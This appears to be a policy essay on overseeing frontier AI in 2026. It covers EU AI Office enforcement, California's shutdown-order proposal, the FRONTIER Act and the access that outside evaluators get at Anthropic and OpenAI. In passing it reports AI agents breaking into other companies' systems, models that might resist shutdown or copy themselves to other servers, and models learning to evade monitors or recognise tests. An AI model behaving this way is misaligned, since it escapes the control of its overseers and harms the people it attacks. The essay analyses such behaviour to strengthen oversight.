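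The lack of an agreed standard is therefore a weak reason to postpone audits of records, security and promised procedures. Waiting could delay the standard, because auditors learn which criteria work by trying to apply them. The missing standard is a much better reason not to let an auditor certify that a model is safe. Someone would first have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and neither the developer nor an auditor it hires has much claim to decide this for everyone else. Brundage and colleagues mention a proposal for governments to set the limit on risk in certain areas and leave private bodies to find efficient ways of staying below it.

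## The case for public oversight bodies

If developers and the auditors they hire shouldn't decide how much risk everyone else has to accept, the obvious alternative is a public authority. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm are not the developer's customers and have no say in what it releases. But they can vote for the politicians who write the law and appoint the regulators, and voters can replace a government that sets the wrong limit on risk.

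A public authority can also demand evidence. Wijk and colleagues could study the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave them access, and they did not cover how OpenAI had responded to it. An authority with legal powers could have demanded records of that response and fined OpenAI if it withheld them.

The power to stop a system matters most when companies are competing. Anthropic no longer promises to pause when a rival might carry on, but a regulator can order both companies to pause. An American order wouldn't bind a developer in China, but it would cover most of Anthropic's competitors.

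### What the EU's AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to request technical documentation from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A fine can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a developer with a turnover of €50 billion would be €1.5 billion. California's SB 53 allows fines of at most $1 million per violation.

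The Office normally starts by requesting information. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to produce documents and any other information needed to show that it complies, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. A developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can eventually have a model removed from the European market.

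The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq. One set dealt with safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, confirmed in dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had written to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic a month later. It asked how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, and about reports that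 new models were becoming harder to monitor.

That is more than any private evaluator could insist on, but the Commission still seems to be at the first stage. In November, several civil society groups and researchers urged EU leaders, in an open letter summarised by Uuk, to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed. They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check such claims, for example about computing power and test results.

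The Office's authority over unreleased models is also in dispute. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Even if the courts accept this reading, the Office would gain authority over such a model only after something had gone wrong. METR argues that models can be dangerous before release, which suggests that this gap is serious.

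### When the EU calls for an outside evaluation

The AI Act only recommends outside evaluation, but the voluntary Code of Practice is firmer. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter promise that qualified independent evaluators will test their most capable models for systemic risks, in addition to the companies' own tests.

A company can do without outside evaluators only if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process, or if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

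Both exceptions seem reasonable. A full outside evaluation of a trivial update adds little, and a company can't hire an evaluator if none is available. Under the first, however, the developer makes the comparison with the older model, and that comparison may depend on the same tests an outsider would have questioned. Anthropic relied on such a comparison when it placed Opus 5.5 below its higher weapons threshold. The second exception could become common, because there are so few evaluation organisations that several large releases in the same month might leave some developers without an evaluator.

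The Code also leaves each company to define its own criteria for acceptable risk. If an outside evaluator reports an alarming result, the developer can still conclude that the risk is acceptable under those criteria, but it has to justify that conclusion to the AI Office.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's company signed only the safety chapter, which contains the rule on outside evaluation. Meta did not sign any of it and must still obey the Act, but it can try to show that it does so another way.

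### Government institutes that test models

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies, but not regulators. They test models that developers choose to show them. In late 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In 2025, according to OpenAI, the American centre found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to take over the systems the agent was using. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

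This work is useful, and the institutes have some advantages over private evaluators. They don't depend on developers for income, and they can consult national security agencies about weapons and cyberattacks. But like METR, they can't compel a developer to hand over a model or its internal records, allow more time for testing, or delay a release because of what the testers found. The American centre works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes.

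OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about the summer's break-ins before the public knew, its officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission was about to gain the power to fine them, and that prospect evidently didn't make them keep quiet. Two companies are a small sample, but their disclosures give some reason to doubt that developers would tell a regulator less than they tell the institutes, which can't punish them.

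### California's plan for standards and shutdown orders

California is considering a much stronger role for the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* on 18 September 2026, after the disclosures about AI agents that had broken into other companies. The order gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on four possible changes to the law:

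- Large developers would have to host independent verification organisations inside their labs for periodic audits and evaluations.
- Such organisations would set the standards for checking the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already have to file.
- Every frontier model would need a "kill switch", and an outside organisation would regularly check that it works.
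- Developers would have to report a wider range of incidents in which they lose control of a model.

The order also brought forward work on California's two new laws about auditors. The agency must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 requires.

The agency responded with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report it prepared with the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The report mainly proposes that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Independent testing would continue through training, development and deployment. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer writes most of its own rules.

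Licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state would therefore see the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment of the company's research speed, even if the public didn't. The state could also revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or lacked expertise, CalMatters reported.

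Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours, according to Al Bayan's Arabic-language article *California moves to wrest the AI off switch from companies*. Shorter deadlines are an improvement, but they don't help with incidents the company hasn't noticed.

The most disputed proposal is the shutdown power. The developer would have the first responsibility for containing a dangerous model. If it couldn't or wouldn't act, and there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, state officials could order the developer to halt the model. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. According to UA.News, officials would also have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the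 threat, and lift the order when the danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what happened.

Al Bayan explains that developers would have to plan a shutdown with their cloud providers, including how to stop training runs, disable agents and restrict access. Outside specialists would test whether a model could resist being shut down or copy parts of itself to other servers. The report concedes that a model already running on independent servers is hard to disable. A shutdown order would therefore work much less well on a model whose weights have been stolen or published than on one the developer still controls.

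The standard of proof is a bigger problem. METR's evidence on Anthropic's research was still ambiguous after 11 weeks, and state officials might have only hours. By the time they had compelling evidence, the attack could be over. This adds to the importance of another recommendation, which would let the state limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI and require developers to disclose how much computing power they use for this. Officials could impose such a limit well before an emergency, if someone can decide where it should be.

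The recommendations need new legislation to take effect, and the state legislature was not due back until 7 December. CalMatters reported that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed the report in general terms. The report covers only catastrophic risk and leaves out job losses, discrimination and harm to children's mental health.

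### New York's RAISE Act and the federal FRONTIER Act

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but legislators dropped this ban in their final agreement with the governor. The office will therefore receive information but have no general power to stop a release.

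The federal FRONTIER Act would go further. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with support from both parties. It would require developers, depending on their size, to adopt risk-management frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the organisations that assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

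Fathom (2026), the nonprofit Andrew Freedman leads, supports the bill because it sets one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and leaves competing verifiers to develop the tests. But Fathom also wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. It is right, because under the bill as introduced, a verifier could report a serious weakness to the government months before the commerce secretary could suspend anything in response.

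The bill's chances were uncertain. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote in December on a larger package. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

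The bill could also weaken oversight in some states. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, its leading Democratic supporter, told Saxena that it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. One national rule would be easier for developers to follow, but if federal officials enforced it weakly, the states might no longer be able to do better.

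Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, published an outline in October, not yet a bill, that would give the government more of the work. Federal officials would write standards for systems capable of causing catastrophic harm, and government testers would examine models alongside independent experts. Auditors would check that developers met the standards before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

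### How five other industries divide the work

A regulator doesn't have to assess every risk itself. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. Mature industries often require companies to model their risks in line with international standards. Based on this, the paper proposes one way to divide the work for AI:

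1. The regulator requires developers to model their risks by an approved method and sets limits on acceptable risk in advance.
2. The developer describes the chains of events that could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe each one is.
3. Independent experts audit the developer's model.
4. The regulator compares the results with its limits before it certifies the system for deployment.

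This arrangement uses the developer's knowledge but doesn't let the developer choose the limit. Touzet and colleagues also want results in units of likelihood and harm, which requires more than the capability scores developers usually publish.

The regulator's method would also have to account for dependencies, where one event changes the probability of another. Suppose an attacker has to get past a model's refusals and then a separate filter, and each stops 99% of attempts. If the two fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds (0.01 × 0.01). If the same attempts defeat both, one in 100 succeeds. A developer that wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of 100, and an auditor should be able to find the mistake without retesting the model.

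AI also fits the comparison less well in another way. All five industries combine estimates of probability with deterministic requirements, which a system has to meet however unlikely the failure they guard against. Nuclear regulators, for example, traditionally require a reactor's emergency cooling to cope with a break in the largest coolant pipe. AI developers can rarely give such a guarantee, because they train their models instead of designing each part and can't fully explain how the models work. A regulator would have to rely mostly on probabilities, and there is little data for estimating the probability of catastrophes that have never happened. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety developers can prove.

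The paper leaves policymakers to decide how much risk is acceptable. They are the right people to decide this, but so far they have mostly avoided doing so. Two regulators could interpret "adequate mitigation" in the FRONTIER Act very differently, so the phrase doesn't set a clear limit.

### Whether regulators have enough staff and expertise

When the AI Office got its enforcement powers, the unit that would use them had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That unit has to oversee several of the richest companies in the world, which release major models every few months. The Office can demand documents from these companies, but that power is of little use if its staff don't have time to read what they receive.

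The Commission has responded by bringing in outside experts. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office's work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. This may be the most efficient remedy, since one engineer who tells staff where to look could save them weeks of reading. Advisers can improve the questions the Office asks, but they can't replace full-time staff who test models and follow up on the answers.

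Developers and governments are also hiring from the same small group. Singer and colleagues disclose that three people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report about California's law now work for developers or the state: Cuéllar at Anthropic, another at OpenAI and a third at the Office of Emergency Services. Such moves spread knowledge in both directions, but a regulator may lose its best staff to the companies it oversees, which can usually pay much more.

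A shortage of staff is a better argument against governments doing all the testing than against public oversight itself. Under the arrangement Touzet and colleagues propose, the regulator needs enough experts to question an audit and recognise a bad one. That is still demanding, but it takes far fewer people than testing every model.

Singer and colleagues give the danger of premature rules as a reason for SB 53's flexible design, and more experts would not remove that danger. California's November report would move to state standards about a year after that law passed. Whether this is too soon depends on the standard. A requirement to isolate dangerous tests from the internet seems safe to write now, given the break-ins of 2026. A numerical limit on the probability of losing control of a model would be much harder to justify, because nobody can yet measure that probability well.

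### Political resistance

A regulator with enough experts may still lack political support. When AI executives called for a slower pace of development in September, President Trump dismissed the idea that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush legislation, WLRN reported. Trump has since signed the White House Accord, but it gives the government no power to compel anything. He has also put pressure on Europe. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, he accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. The Commission may hesitate to take a leading American model off the market if doing so is likely to start a trade dispute.

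The politics can change, however. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections, and voter surveys suggested that concerns about AI and data centres had contributed, as the Financial Times reported in an article Uuk summarises. The new majority could pass a stronger law, though the president could veto it. A statutory regulator would be somewhat harder to weaken than a voluntary accord because the president would need Congress to repeal the law, but he could appoint people who don't want to enforce it.

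The opposite danger is that officials use their powers too readily. A governor or president who could halt an AI model might threaten a company for political reasons, or respond to a false alarm by shutting down a service that hospitals depend on. California's proposal addresses this through court review and the requirement to use the least restrictive measure. Those protections seem adequate for a brief emergency order. They would help less if officials mostly used the threat of an order to get concessions in private, because no court would review the threat.

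Supporters of the AI Act worry more that the Commission will do too little. Chloé Touzet, lead author of the five-industry comparison, works for SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission in July to use its new powers early. She told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". Nearly four months after enforcement began, the Commission was still sending questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

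## How much a reviewer must be allowed to see

When the Commission sends a company written questions, the company decides what to include in its answers. A reviewer needs to see the evidence behind those answers to check them, but developers have reasons to withhold some of it.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the negotiations who said Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. Some details are also dangerous in themselves, since a full account of how someone got past a safeguard would help others do the same. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says that for both reasons it can't publish everything about its safety work, and gives the computing power and training behind its models as examples of commercially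 sensitive information.

Reviewers answer that they can't contradict a claim if they never see the evidence for it. That evidence is often what a company wants to keep secret. For example, knowing how much computing power went into a training run is valuable to a competitor, but METR also needed to know this to judge whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research or the company was just using more computers.

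Reuters reported that the companies and evaluators discussed two precautions against leaks. Lab employees would watch the evaluators as they worked, and an evaluator embedded at one lab could not work at another at the same time. Both would reduce the danger, but they have serious drawbacks. An engineer is unlikely to criticise a safety decision in front of a manager. There are only a few dozen evaluation organisations, so a ban on working for two labs at once would leave some developers without an experienced reviewer. It would also make companies harder to compare.

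Evaluators can also protect secrets themselves. METR (2026) restricts its internal services to approved devices, controls which programs can run on its computers, and lets researchers view transcripts only from models they are authorised to use. These are sensible measures against theft, though METR's two security incidents this year show that attackers are interested. They do less to stop a researcher from taking what he remembers to a job at a rival, but the developer's own staff pose the same risk.

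### What each kind of access lets a reviewer conclude

A reviewer with an ordinary customer's access can prove that a released model will do something, such as write working attack code. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it, or a separate filter may have blocked the response. The reviewer also learns nothing about models that only the company's staff use.

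Developers can reduce this doubt without disclosing much. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) could query the final model, a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and a version that showed its raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. The chain of thought may reveal that the model suspected it was being tested, although a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that influences it.

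A reviewer also needs access to the version that will be released. OpenAI said its own red-teaming had confirmed that GPT-5.5's launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test that configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The institute had the skill to check the claim, but without a proper test the public had to rely on OpenAI's own account.

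A reviewer who can work with the weights can train the model further to bring out abilities it may be hiding, or look inside it for signs that it recognises a test. Finding no such ability after this training supports a much stronger conclusion than finding none by prompting alone. But nobody can yet reliably read a model's aims from its weights. The weights are the most valuable thing a developer has to lose, but a reviewer can study them on the developer's own machines without taking a copy.

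Training records help explain why a model behaves as it does. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's July proposal that outside investigators should be able to run automated classifiers over the training data, for instance to count how often similar incidents had already happened in training. For a more thorough investigation, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the behaviour changes. If agents trained without certain tasks don't attack test infrastructure, that is good evidence that those tasks contributed to the behaviour.

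To judge whether a company behaved responsibly, a reviewer needs internal documents and messages, which record who knew about a problem and when. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, METR received three kinds of non-public evidence: documents Anthropic already had, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. The existing documents are perhaps the most trustworthy, because they weren't written for METR. Written answers can be precise, but a company can have several people polish them before sending them.

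Unrestricted conversation with staff is weak evidence on its own, since an employee may be mistaken or have a grudge, but it is a very good way to find out what else to ask for. A reviewer can't request the log of an incident she has never heard of, and the engineer who would mention it may not be on any list of suggested contacts.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given METR employee-level access, and OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. OpenAI chose METR; Transluce; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out Anthropic's terms, and Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's at length.

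| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six from Apollo; OpenAI approves individual team members in many cases |
| Duration | No end date reported | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027. METR: a first phase on one training run |
| Systems | Company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits | Apollo: selected models and training snapshots, relevant training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. METR: snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce: selected models, alignment tests and results, safety case documents. Goodfire: "deep access" to internal models and systems |
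| Staff contact | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, outside the excluded categories | Apollo and Transluce: staff OpenAI has approved; others on request. No assessor can read the company's Slack |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it was justified | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |
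| Publication | METR publishes its own assessments of risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo: two reports. Transluce: nothing about models used only internally. Goodfire: some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's terms are clearly broader, but only METR has them. Reuters reported that Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter of the August Risk Report on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic could therefore block publication of a critical review of the chapter most relevant to its most embarrassing disclosure, the missing bioweapon filters. Anthropic says it will consider giving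 SecureBio wider access and publication rights after the review.

Both companies can redact, but under different rules. Anthropic's redactions must fit categories that existed before METR found anything, which makes it harder to invent a reason for hiding bad news. OpenAI can redact "confidential information", which could include almost anything it hasn't published. The rule against redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable helps, but an unfavourable finding will often rest on confidential evidence, and outsiders can't tell which was the reason for the redaction. Apollo's right to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions is therefore important. It can tell readers that OpenAI removed the main evidence for a finding, so they know how much they are taking on trust.

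Under OpenAI's attestation rule, Apollo also can't publish information it learned in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule is defensible because a public report shouldn't present one engineer's guess as fact, but it also lets the company under assessment judge the evidence against it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues switched off a monitor for a weekend. If the logs Apollo can see don't cover that weekend and OpenAI won't confirm the story, readers will learn that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but not what it was.

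Neither company started from these terms. In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that evaluators should publish key findings without strict editorial control by the companies. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, then signed an open letter demanding independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Yet as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic had softened its position in some of the talks. The letter and the publicity may have contributed, which would mean that the terms depend partly on public attention.

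### METR's proposal and Altman's pledge

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, published in October, has separate parts on alignment, on whether a developer's agents could get away with serious harm, and on how much AI is accelerating research.

The alignment part covers a developer's internal incidents and whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model might stop cheating or it might learn to avoid the monitor, and the monitor would report fewer incidents either way. To tell which happened, a reviewer would want to compare snapshots of the model from before and after the penalties, and to run tests that were not used in training.

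METR says its researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). Reuters reported that METR also wants private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

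Anthropic's terms come fairly close to this. The exclusion of model architecture may cause trouble, because training code usually reveals a good deal about it, and Anthropic will have to decide which parts of the code count as architecture.

OpenAI's terms allow METR to do part of what it proposed. Within the largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, METR can set its own priorities, sample snapshots and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed. This access is valuable and could answer the question about suppressed evidence for that run. But METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and gave the Hugging Face attack as its example of an incident to analyse. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive".

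The terms are further from what Sam Altman promised. On 12 September he pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz is glad OpenAI made the November agreements and thinks it picked good partners, but he says the access is "nothing like employee level". He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The accord is much easier to satisfy because it doesn't say how the reviews should work.

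### Approved contacts and narrow scopes

The critics mainly complain that OpenAI has decided in advance where the assessors may look. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, HeadTopics' copy of an NPR report. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She wants reviewers to interview staff because staff can tell them what they are missing.

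This rule would probably most deter employees with serious worries, since OpenAI would learn who had approached the assessors. HeadTopics reports that Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed safety researchers, who had been OpenAI's contact for the Hugging Face investigators, responded that embedded auditing can't achieve its purpose if a company just hires the auditors for one task and doesn't let them see what its own staff see.

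The narrow scopes can hide problems even if everybody at OpenAI is honest. Each assessor could do its job well and find nothing wrong while the serious problem lies in a training run or a decision that none of them examined. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments protect against blind spots, but a company probably cannot list its own blind spots when it draws up the scope.

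Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, concludes that an investigation is not truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what it covers. The criticism is right in that the public can infer very little from a favourable report about anything outside its scope. It is too strong if it means the reports will be worthless, because Apollo could still publish something damaging about the claims it was allowed to test.

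OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that it will share what it learns to help establish good practice. According to HeadTopics, OpenAI added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally.

There is no standard, but this explains less than OpenAI suggests. METR had published a detailed proposal a month earlier, and Anthropic had shown that a competitor could accept something close to it. Altman's pledge also supplied a standard of its own, because OpenAI knows what its employees can see.

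The promise of deeper access is easier to believe. Transluce's intended second assessment would include more models and information on how test results affect release decisions. OpenAI has provisionally agreed to a broader METR study of its monitoring, though they haven't settled the scope. OpenAI also gave the Hugging Face investigators more time when they found gaps in the data. Starting with a narrow project isn't unreasonable, and Anthropic does the same with new evaluators. But METR was not new to OpenAI, and none of these plans requires OpenAI to do anything by a particular date.

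Anthropic compares METR's team to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he says, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with what they can now read. He is right that wide access doesn't mean wide coverage. Still, the six can choose what to read, so a company that wanted to hide something would have to guess what they would pick.

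### One claim under both sets of terms

Anthropic claimed in its February Risk Report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR criticised the support for this claim. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the claim relied substantially on three kinds of non-public evidence: Anthropic's internal tests of research ability, its monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff who used the models. The Risk Report only summarised the results.

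With the access it got in October, METR could do much more than criticise the argument. It could rerun some of the research tests, look at the monitoring data directly, and talk to people who had answered the survey. Someone who had said the model couldn't do a colleague's job might turn out to have used it for only a few days, or to have since changed his mind. If several people said this, METR could report that the survey was weak evidence, and Anthropic couldn't stop it. But if staff told METR that AI's biggest contribution had been a better model architecture, METR would have trouble judging how much that mattered, because the details are off limits.

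If OpenAI made the same claim, none of its four assessors could properly check it. None of their scopes covers the speed of research, although METR has published a method for studying it. If an approved engineer told Apollo that agents now design most of the experiments, Apollo could publish this only with OpenAI's attestation or independent proof. The records Apollo will receive are about something else.

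OpenAI's terms suit a different claim, that its models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This is one of the four claims Apollo will assess. Apollo can examine the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged and decide whether any of it was an attempt to work against the company. It can also run its own tests to see whether the monitors would notice such an attempt. An incident that the monitors missed and that engineers discussed only on Slack would be harder to find. Apollo could therefore say with some confidence that none of the flagged behaviour was subversion, but it would not have enough evidence to say that no subversion had taken place. At Anthropic, METR could ask around about missed incidents without first telling the company who it wanted to talk to.

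California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, may eventually see more of OpenAI's records than any of its assessors do. In November the state sued the company, and Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case goes ahead, the court can order OpenAI to hand over relevant Slack messages, including those written by people who are not on an approved list.

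## Who pays, chooses and can silence the reviewer

Evaluators usually have to stay on good terms with an AI company to keep their access, whereas a court can order OpenAI to hand over its messages. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, evaluators have told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind California's register of AI auditors, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", and she wants to know what they are leaving out.

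### How a reviewer loses independence without fraud

The best-known warning comes from accounting. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions from it in consulting fees. The audit fee already gave Andersen a reason to keep Enron happy, and the consulting fees made that reason stronger. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that when signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them rather than upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

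Reviewers can also become biased without noticing. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. It also cites two studies of credit rating agencies. In one, an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt more accurately than the colleagues who dealt with the business side. The other compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the first agency probably had more business at stake.

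Koivula and Tlaie add equity and job moves to the list. Many people who know enough to assess frontier models have worked for a company that builds them, and they usually can't sell their shares for a certain period, during which a damaging report could cost them money. An assessor with no shares may still hope to work for the company one day, just as regulators sometimes hope to work for the firms they oversee.

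Control over publication can also put pressure on an evaluator before the developer redacts anything. An evaluator who knows that the developer will read the draft may drop a sentence expressing doubt to avoid an argument about it. Readers will then see no sign that anything was left out.

### Who pays the evaluators now

METR has gone further than most to avoid taking developers' money. It relies on donations, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, though they give it substantial free use of their models. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder explained in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR used to be open to these if they came from people below senior level and made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule is an improvement, because employees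 who own shares have much the same interest as their employer.

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Its total contributions in 2024 were $13.6 million. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because donors can spread a commitment over several years. In October 2024, for example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a single funding initiative, more than METR's contributions for that whole year. Still, METR is clearly much richer than it was, and it has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

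METR's funding hasn't freed it from pressure to stay on good terms with AI companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will keep wanting to work with them, CalMatters reported. METR has also disclosed that its free computing power and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies", according to NPR.

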